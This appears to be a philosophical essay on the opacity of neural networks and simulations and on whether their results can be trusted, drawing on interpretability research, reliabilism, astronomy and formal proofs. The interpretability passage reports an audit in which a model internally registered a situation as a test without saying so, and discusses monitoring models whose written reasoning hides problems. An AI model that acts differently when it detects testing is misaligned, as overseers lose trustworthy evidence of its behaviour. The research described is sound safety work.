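Boge claimed that what-opacity is unique to deep neural networks, which are networks with many layers. Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, doubts that their opacity is special. He calls a network inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. He calls it training-opaque if they cannot say how its weights came from the training data. Other writers had attributed networks' opacity to five properties: size, use of continuous values, nonlinearity, reliance on internal quantities with no defined meaning, and training on small batches of data in a particular order.

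Søgaard tests each property by adding it to a model that people already find transparent, such as a small decision tree, which is a nested set of if-then rules. A tree with millions of rules is too much for anyone to grasp, so size is enough to cause inference-opacity. Nonlinearity is not. One of his examples has two rules:

- If x is over 30, f is 3x + 4; otherwise f is x.
- If f is over 15, the output is 4f + 3; otherwise the output is x.

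For x = 10 the output is 10, for x = 20 it is 83, and for x = 40 it is 499. The function is nonlinear, but anyone can follow it. Søgaard also doesn't think that undefined internal quantities are a difficulty in themselves. Scientists often combine variables, as when they use mass as shorthand for volume times density. He ends with the hypothesis that no small model is inference-opaque. He calls it a bold empirical hypothesis and admits he has not proved that size is the only cause of such opacity.

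If the hypothesis is true, networks are hard to understand for much the same reason as simulations. But the argument about internal quantities is less convincing than the one about nonlinearity, because mass already has a name and a place in physics. A fairer test would use a unit such as h = max(0, 0.7x − 1.1y + 0.4z), which corresponds to nothing familiar. This hardly matters in a small network, where the formula is short enough to be the explanation, but the formulas in a large network are far too long, so a person needs a summary in terms of what the units stand for. Weather models are also too long to follow, but meteorologists can summarise a run by saying that a front moved east. A simulation usually comes with the concepts for such a summary, while a trained network does not.

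This fits Beisbart's diagnosis in *In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?* (2026). Beisbart collects the difficulties that scientists report, such as trouble predicting what a model will do, treats them like symptoms of a disease, and asks whether Humphreys' kind of opacity is the cause. He concludes that it applies to some forms of machine learning and is part of the cause. Another part is that researchers currently lack informative higher-level descriptions of their models.

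Beisbart leaves philosophers to choose between using "opacity" as an umbrella term for all of these difficulties and reserving it for one specific problem that does much to explain them. The broad use is closer to how scientists talk, but it makes it hard to say whether a network is opaque, because someone may be able to predict its outputs without knowing how to correct its errors. The narrower use seems better for research. If the specific problem is the lack of higher-level descriptions, it may also be temporary, unlike the limit that the human lifespan puts on how much of a computation a person can survey.

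### The opacity of learning

Søgaard traces training-opacity to the order in which the computer uses the data. Suppose a single weight starts at 0 and each example moves it halfway towards a target. If the targets are 1 and then 0, the weight moves to 0.5 and then to 0.25. If the order is reversed, it stays at 0 and then moves to 0.5. Someone who sees the final weight and the two examples cannot tell how the examples produced the weight unless she knows their order. Søgaard concludes that even a network with two weights is training-opaque, because developers do not record the order.

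But this is a matter of record-keeping. If the developers save the order and the starting weights, anyone can repeat the calculation for a tiny network. For a large one, the number of steps is again the obstacle. Training a model with 10^11 weights on 10^13 fragments of text takes about 6 × 10^24 operations, using the usual estimate of six per weight per fragment. Eight billion people each checking one operation a second would need about 24 million years.

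Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, argue that complete records would not be enough to remove learning opacity. They use this term to mean that researchers do not understand how the weights develop during training or why certain large-scale effects appear. One such effect is grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later begins to do well on new ones. Grokking surprises the network's designers even though they have full access to the training process.

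Stein and Raidl treat training as a dynamical system, the kind of model physicists use to describe natural systems that change over time. Its state is the full set of weights, the training algorithm determines how that state changes, and the data are the environment. They identify three sources of opacity. Small differences in the starting weights can grow into large differences later, much as a tiny push can determine which way a ball rolls off the ridge of a roof. Training also involves feedback, because the current weights affect the error, which determines the next change to the weights. Finally, the course of training is sensitive to the data. Because these properties are fundamental to how networks learn, Stein and Raidl think some of the opacity may be irreducible.

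Weather and climate models share the first two properties, so in this respect networks again resemble simulations. Training may still be explainable. Meteorologists cannot say where a particular storm will be in two months, but they can explain why storms form. Researchers might likewise explain grokking without predicting the final value of any weight.

### What interpretability research can remove

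Interpretability researchers try to supply the missing descriptions. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (Wetzel, Ha and colleagues, 2025) describes this as translating what a machine has learned into language humans can understand. A translation may be local, covering a single prediction, or global, covering a learned concept in general. It may also be mechanistic, following the internal operations, or functional, only relating inputs to outputs. LIME, an early local method from 2016, fits a simple linear model to a system's behaviour around one case. As Creel explains, it can show a doctor which items in a patient's record counted towards a diagnosis, even though the original system doesn't contain those reasons in readable form.

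Any account of a large network that is short enough to read has to leave out most of it. Søgaard compares this to summarising a long novel, where a shorter summary is easier to understand but leaves out more. Removing 95% of the weights from a million-weight network would still leave 50,000, far too many to grasp.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic long pursued the more ambitious aim of a complete account of how a network works, by decomposing models into understandable components. Over the past year the team has turned mostly to work that can help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. Lindsey's reasons include the need to investigate unwanted behaviour and the concern that a model's outputs and written reasoning will reveal fewer problems as the model does more of its processing without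 writing it down. Lindsey adds that a complete account has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic uses such tools in its monitoring, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) had already announced a similar change by Google DeepMind's team in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

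*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to make the translation. The method uses two copies of a language model. One turns a list of internal numbers, called an activation, into text, and the other tries to recover the numbers from the text alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate recovery. In an audit of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the method found signs that the model represented a situation as a test when its written output did not mention this. The researchers supported the finding with independent methods.

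That support matters because the training does not directly reward text that is true or even readable. The two copies could settle on wording that lets one copy recover the numbers but misleads a human reader. The researchers report that the explanations became more informative as training went on. This is good evidence that the text carries information about the activation, but it does not show that any particular sentence is correct.

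Some researchers remain more hopeful about understanding the network's own parts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) argues that the field misread its early evidence of tangled units, such as a famous unit that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of units have one main job, counting a unit's positive and negative responses separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of units interpretable by its most generous measure.

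Cammarata offers this as a working hypothesis. If it is correct, Humphreys' description of network representations as distributed is less accurate than it seemed in 2021. But as Creel's point about tracing a network implies, a list of what each unit does would still not explain how billions of units together produce an answer.

Under Humphreys' definition, one unknown relevant element is enough to make a process opaque. If every operation is relevant, an account of half the network therefore leaves it as opaque as before. But if relevance depends on the question, as Zednik proposes, a partial account may be enough. An auditor who asks only whether a model registered a situation as a test may need to know just a few internal states and their effect on the output, and an account of those could make the process transparent to her for that purpose. She has to know them, though, and a translation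 that is sometimes wrong, when she can't tell which times, may give her only a well-founded suspicion.

Beisbart (2021) defines opacity by how difficult it is for average scientists to know and understand why an outcome arose, so partial accounts can reduce it by degrees. A text that says an activation concerns being tested makes one output easier to investigate. To understand that output in Beisbart's demanding sense, scientists would also need to say how it would have differed without the activation, which they can check by altering the activation and rerunning the model. Even then, they would have made only one application of the model less opaque. The opacity of the method depends on its typical applications, so auditing a single incident does little to reduce it unless the same tools also work on ordinary outputs with reasonable effort.

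## Can we trust results that no one can survey?

If a computed result could be justifiably believed only after checking every step, almost nobody could justifiably believe a weather forecast. In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek accept that most scientific computations are essentially opaque to humans, but argue that scientists can still be justified in believing the results. Their view, computational reliabilism, bases this justification on the reliability of the process instead of a survey of its steps.

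### What reliabilism requires

According to reliabilism, a theory that the philosopher Alvin Goldman set out in 1979, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. The believer does not have to know how the process works, so someone with good eyesight can justifiably believe that there is a cup on the table while knowing nothing about the retina. A single success is not enough, however. Goldman compares belief-forming processes to espresso machines. A bad machine may make one good cup by luck, but only a reliable machine makes it likely that the next cup will be good too.

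Durán and Formanek apply this to simulations. Slightly reworded, their principle is:

- If S believes a claim p about a simulation's results because of the simulation m, and m is reliable, then S is justified in believing p.

A person doesn't need to survey every step of a computation to trust its result. Surveying the steps would be one way to find out whether the computation is reliable, but people can also test it by checking its outputs, as they test a thermometer by checking its readings.

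Under standard reliabilism, a believer needs no evidence that the process that produced the belief is reliable. Durán and Formanek think this fits science badly, because researchers work hard to show that their programs can be trusted. They therefore add that a scientist who relies on a test of a simulation must have reasons to think the test is reliable. In Schelling's model of segregation, for instance, a random-number generator may place the individuals on the board at the start. If its numbers are not really random, nobody should trust the results, so somebody has to test the generator and then justify that test. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain of justification ends.

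### Four sources of reliability

Their first source is verification and validation. Verification tests whether a program solves its equations correctly, which includes checking the code, the input data and the size of the numerical errors in a particular run. Validation compares the results with measurements of the real system. For example, a physicist can validate a pendulum program by timing a real pendulum.

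The second source is robustness analysis, in which researchers build different models of the same thing and see which results they share. Durán and Formanek cite a study by Ajelli and colleagues that compared two simulations of an influenza-like epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people, while the other divided the population into areas linked by travel. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, which is good evidence that the timing does not depend on how a model represents contacts between people. But the second had 5–10% more of the population affected, which the researchers traced to its assumption that people within an area mix evenly. Both simulations also started from the same conditions, so their agreement could not reveal a mistake in those conditions.

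The other two sources are the record of past successes and failures with similar techniques, and the knowledge of experts, who choose the assumptions and judge whether a result is plausible. Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge rather weak by itself, because it can be idiosyncratic, and they rank verification and validation above it. Yet they say that climate science relies more on experts than on validation, because data are scarce. By their ranking, then, a long-range climate prediction is less justified than a forecast of tomorrow's weather, which forecasters can check a day later.

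### Durán's version for algorithms

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, a chapter of a 2026 book on the philosophy of machine learning, extends the theory from simulations to algorithms in general. He contrasts it with the view that people justify an output by showing how the algorithm's inner workings produced it. He looks instead for "reliability indicators", which he sorts into three types:

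- Technical performance includes accuracy, error handling, and the quality of the data and code.
- Scientific practice covers how well the algorithm incorporates the concepts, theories and expertise of its field.
- Social assessment covers debate, replication and testing by the communities that accept or reject the algorithm.

Indicators can also count against a system. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients overdoses because of software errors. Its makers had tested the software too little, its error messages were cryptic, and the machine had no backup mechanism to prevent overdoses. An algorithm may also be reliable in only one place. When hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried IBM's cancer system Watson for Oncology, only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched the judgement of local doctors.

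Durán's main example is a network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to classify people as criminal or non-criminal from about 1,850 identity photographs. Durán gives its accuracy as about 95%. When Wu and Zhang retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that the network had not simply memorised the photographs. Durán still denies that anyone could justifiably believe its outputs, because criminality depends on laws and social circumstances, and the network had no connection to any scientific knowledge about them.

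Durán uses the case to argue against transparency, but it is at least as much of a problem for a simple form of reliabilism. Wu and Zhang defended their network by citing its high rate of correct answers, not by explaining its inner workings, and a high rate of correct answers is what a reliabilist would normally look for. Durán can reply that reliability means a tendency to be right over a suitable range of cases, and he doubts that the accuracy would hold on a larger and more varied set of photographs. If so, the scientific indicators matter because they help to predict where an algorithm will fail, but inspecting what the network was responding to might have helped to predict that too.

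### Objections to computational reliabilism

Beisbart objects that validation does not show whether the equations were solved correctly. An error in the model and an error in the calculation can cancel each other. Suppose a model's equations, solved exactly, give a temperature of 18 degrees, but a coding mistake adds 2 and the thermometer reads 20. The output matches the measurement even though both the model and the calculation are wrong, and the match may disappear in other conditions. Durán and Formanek can answer that this is why their list also includes verification. But modellers usually verify a program on simple problems with known solutions, so they still have to assume that it works equally well on the problem they care about.

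*Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* (Alvarado 2024), later a chapter in the same 2026 book, raises three problems. The first is how warrant transfers from the indicators to the algorithm's results, since a skilled team with a good record can still write a bad program. The second is that features internal to a system may be indispensable to its reliability, and the third is a kind of opacity related to errors. The second problem seems real, because several of Durán's "external" indicators, such as the choice of network architecture, are about the system's internals. Durán can reply that a person may know such facts without tracing how any particular output arose. This preserves his main claim but blurs his distinction between internal and external justification.

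Humphreys favoured a version of reliabilism but also objected to it. In 2004 he had concluded that computational science must stop insisting on transparency. In 2020 he argued that a rare error can be so serious that people should stop calling the process reliable. Suppose a face-recognition program identifies the right person in 99,999 cases out of 100,000 and once places an innocent person at a murder scene. Humphreys thought such a mistake could undermine the belief that the program provides knowledge.

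*In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán 2025) first separates random errors from systematic ones. If the same serious error appears when researchers repeat the run, it is probably systematic. Repeating the run can expose a temporary hardware fault, but it cannot show how widespread an error is, because most programs repeat any mistake when given the same input.

For systematic errors, Durán proposes that people state the conditions under which an algorithm is reliable. A face-recognition program, for example, may be reliable for bare faces but not for masked ones. An Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 37 seconds into its flight because software reused from Ariane 4 stored its horizontal velocity as a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. The software had worked at Ariane 4's lower velocities. Stating that limit in advance would have been useful, but if engineers add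 a new condition only after each failure, they can go on calling almost any program reliable.

*The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* applies a similar worry to medicine. In its example, a doctor uses an opaque AI system to predict whether a patient's breast cancer will return. The system is usually right, but it could malfunction, and the doctor cannot check its answer. A mistake would be grave. The paper argues that a doctor who forms a true belief from the system's answer is merely lucky and so doesn't have knowledge. This argument relies on a safety condition, under which a person knows something only if their belief could not easily have been false. From the doctor's perspective, the belief could easily be false despite the evidence that the system is reliable.

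A reliabilist can reply that the argument would also count against too much of ordinary medicine, since doctors rely on laboratory tests that they cannot repeat themselves. But laboratories run control samples and have long experience of how their tests fail. If hospitals had comparable checks for an AI system, the doctor's belief would depend less on luck. Even with a justified belief about the risk, the doctor would still need to consider the treatment's harms and what the patient wants before recommending chemotherapy.

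### Opaque methods in black hole imaging

In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (July 2026), the philosophers Doboszewski and Elder compare opaque simulations and opaque networks within one field. They study the Event Horizon Telescope, a worldwide array of radio telescopes that produced the first images of black holes. To interpret those images, astronomers simulate hot, magnetised gas near a black hole. For Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, they compared their simulations with eleven facts drawn from observation. No simulation matched all eleven. Six of the more experimental ones seemed to match them all at first, but each failed at least one test when the astronomers ran them longer.

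The astronomers cannot tell whether the fault lies in the physics, the numerical methods or one of the measurements. This opacity, which is unrelated to machine learning, worries Doboszewski and Elder because it prevents the astronomers from knowing what to change.

They contrast it with a network that searched the Hubble Space Telescope's archive for asteroid trails. Volunteers had found 1,488 trails, which served as training data. The network then reported 2,487 new ones, of which scientists confirmed 1,701, or about 68%. Nobody needed to know how the network recognised a trail, because experts could look at the pictures. The network's output was not trustworthy by itself, since the experts did not confirm almost a third of it.

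Doboszewski and Elder propose four conditions for trusting such a method:

- The training data should cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities.
- Researchers should keep track of the biases that their choices may introduce.
- They should test the method on cases they already know about from other evidence.
- In unfamiliar territory, its results should agree with those of independent methods.

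The first three are enough for repeated observations of a familiar black hole. The fourth matters when researchers claim that a method shows something new. For example, a machine-learning method called PRIMO produced a sharper image of the black hole in the galaxy M87 by learning from 30,720 simulated snapshots. Some of the added detail is finer than the telescopes can resolve. No independent method can confirm that detail, so Doboszewski and Elder would not treat conclusions drawn from it as reliable.

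They conclude that once astronomers have established a method's reliability in this way, there is little reason to demand that it also be interpretable. This is persuasive for astronomy, but they recognise that the stakes there are low, and they see good reasons to prefer interpretable models in criminal sentencing. They also describe a network that estimated the universe's matter density from a single simulated galaxy, with an accuracy of up to 10%. Outside checks showed that it failed on galaxies from a different set of simulations, but researchers could not easily find out why. An explanation of what the network had learned would have helped them correct it.

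### Using an opaque model to make a discovery

Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, argues that scientists can use a neural network's output as a source of ideas without having to trust it as a finding. He uses an old distinction between how scientists arrive at an idea and how they justify it. A chemist may get an idea from a dream, provided that the evidence for it comes from elsewhere.

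One of his cases comes from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians describe a knot by its invariants, quantities that stay the same however someone bends or stretches it. Some are geometric and others are algebraic. In 2021, researchers trained a network to predict an algebraic invariant, the signature σ, from the geometric ones. It was right about 78% of the time, against 25% for chance, which suggested that the two kinds were related. The researchers then measured how strongly each geometric quantity affected the predictions and found that three mattered most. The mathematicians combined these into a new quantity, the slope, and guessed how it was related to the signature. They found counterexamples to their first guess, revised it, and proved that for some constant c every hyperbolic knot K satisfies

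|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) · inj(K)⁻³

Here vol is the volume and inj is the injectivity radius. The network does not appear in the proof, so the theorem would still be true if the network's 78% accuracy had been a fluke.

This is a complete answer for cases like the knot theorem, but it covers only part of science. Duede gives protein-structure prediction as an example in which scientists treat a network's outputs as findings. A doctor who uses a network to predict whether a cancer will return also treats its output as the answer. For these uses, scientists still need evidence that the network is reliable, and in another paper Duede accepts that they can in principle have it.

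### Proofs that a machine can check

In mathematics, a program can check every step of a proof even when no person could. A mathematician or an AI system writes the proof in a formal language in which every inference must follow a fixed rule. A proof checker such as Lean then checks each inference and rejects the proof if any breaks a rule.

The largest example so far concerns the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. A group is a set of operations, such as the rotations of a cube, that can be combined and undone. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages, which would take about four years to read at ten pages a day. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026), the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, completed it in 24 days. The work exposed errors in the published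 arguments, most of them minor.

The checker establishes that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and the earlier steps, but not that the formal statement expresses what mathematicians meant. In Lean, for example, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 3 − 5 = 0. Lean will therefore accept a proof that a − b is never negative for natural numbers a and b, although this is false of ordinary subtraction. To rule out such mismatches, someone has to read the definitions and the final statement, which are far shorter than the proof.

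The checker might also contain a mistake. Its designers reduce this risk by letting only a small core program accept or reject steps, and experts can read that program. Other people can also write independent checkers to test the same proof. The checker's run remains too long for anyone to survey, so mathematicians still rely on what Durán and Formanek would call a reliable process. But the chain of trust they could not end is much shorter here, and leads to a program that people can read, the axioms, and the hardware.

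A checked proof can also leave everyone without what Bassler called global surveyability, a grasp of why the theorem is true.

A network's ordinary answer comes with no such certificate. If a second machine rechecked every multiplication and addition behind a prediction that a cancer will return, it would show that the network had calculated its output correctly, but not that the cancer will return, because no rule of inference leads from the network's weights to what will happen to the patient. A simulation falls in between. Mathematicians can sometimes prove that a program solves its equations to within a certain error, but only measurements can show that the equations fit the world. If a language model writes a formal proof, though, its opacity hardly matters, because the checker treats the proof the same way whoever wrote it.

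### Are humans displaced?

Humphreys feared that computers were pushing people away from the centre of science. Ratti reformulates this as a worry about losing "epistemic control", which comes in degrees and depends on two conditions:

- Tracking means that a method responds to the standards that scientists in the field accept.
- Tracing means that one or more scientists can explain, in the field's own terms, how the method reached its result.

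Biologists can compare each stage of a polymerase chain reaction, a laboratory technique for copying DNA, with current standards and explain how the final product arose. The network described earlier, which sorted scans by a non-medical shortcut, fails the tracking condition. If nobody can follow how it processes the scans, it also fails the tracing condition.

Ratti thinks Humphreys was too pessimistic, partly because the loss of control depends on the scientists' goal. In cancer genomics, researchers cannot turn a large network into an account of the mechanism that causes a tumour. But if they only want to sort tumours into types, they can satisfy the tracking condition by comparing the network's classes with clinical and laboratory measurements.

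The other reason is that people make many decisions about a system besides those that training makes for them. They choose the data, for example, and decide what counts as good performance. One common measure combines precision P, the share of a system's positive results that are correct, with recall R, the share of real cases that it finds:

F = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

For a cancer test, someone has to choose β according to whether a missed tumour is worse than a false alarm, which the network cannot determine. If one test has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6, and another has a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.9, both score 0.72 with β = 1. With β = 2, which gives recall more weight, the second test scores higher, by 0.82 to 0.64. With β = 0.5, the first scores higher by the same margin.

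Ratti also accepts that networks can, in turn, influence what biologists value. Because networks are better at prediction than at explaining mechanisms, biologists who adopt them may come to value prediction more. He concludes that humans can only partly control such science.

In *Why Are Human Epistemic Agents Not Displaced in Machine Learning Scientific Inquiries?*, Styger, de Heer Kloots and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view by looking at everyone involved in producing a result, not just the algorithm. They argue that human displacement comes in degrees, depending on which tasks scientists hand over and how much of each. They also make the stronger claim that scientists cannot leave the creation, testing and interpretation of machine-learning outputs to machine learning itself.

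Axiom Math's project gives some reason to doubt the stronger claim. AI agents wrote the formal proof, and a proof checker, not a learned model, tested it. People still directed the work, and someone had to judge whether the formal theorem was the intended one. The claim may soon be out of date about who does the daily work, but it is more convincing about who decides what the work is for and what would count as success.

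Neither argument fully answers Humphreys. His hybrid scenario still includes people, and his concern was whether they could understand and evaluate what the machines produce. A hospital committee that chooses β = 2 has decided that missed tumours are worse than false alarms, but its members still cannot explain why the network flagged one patient's scan and not another's.
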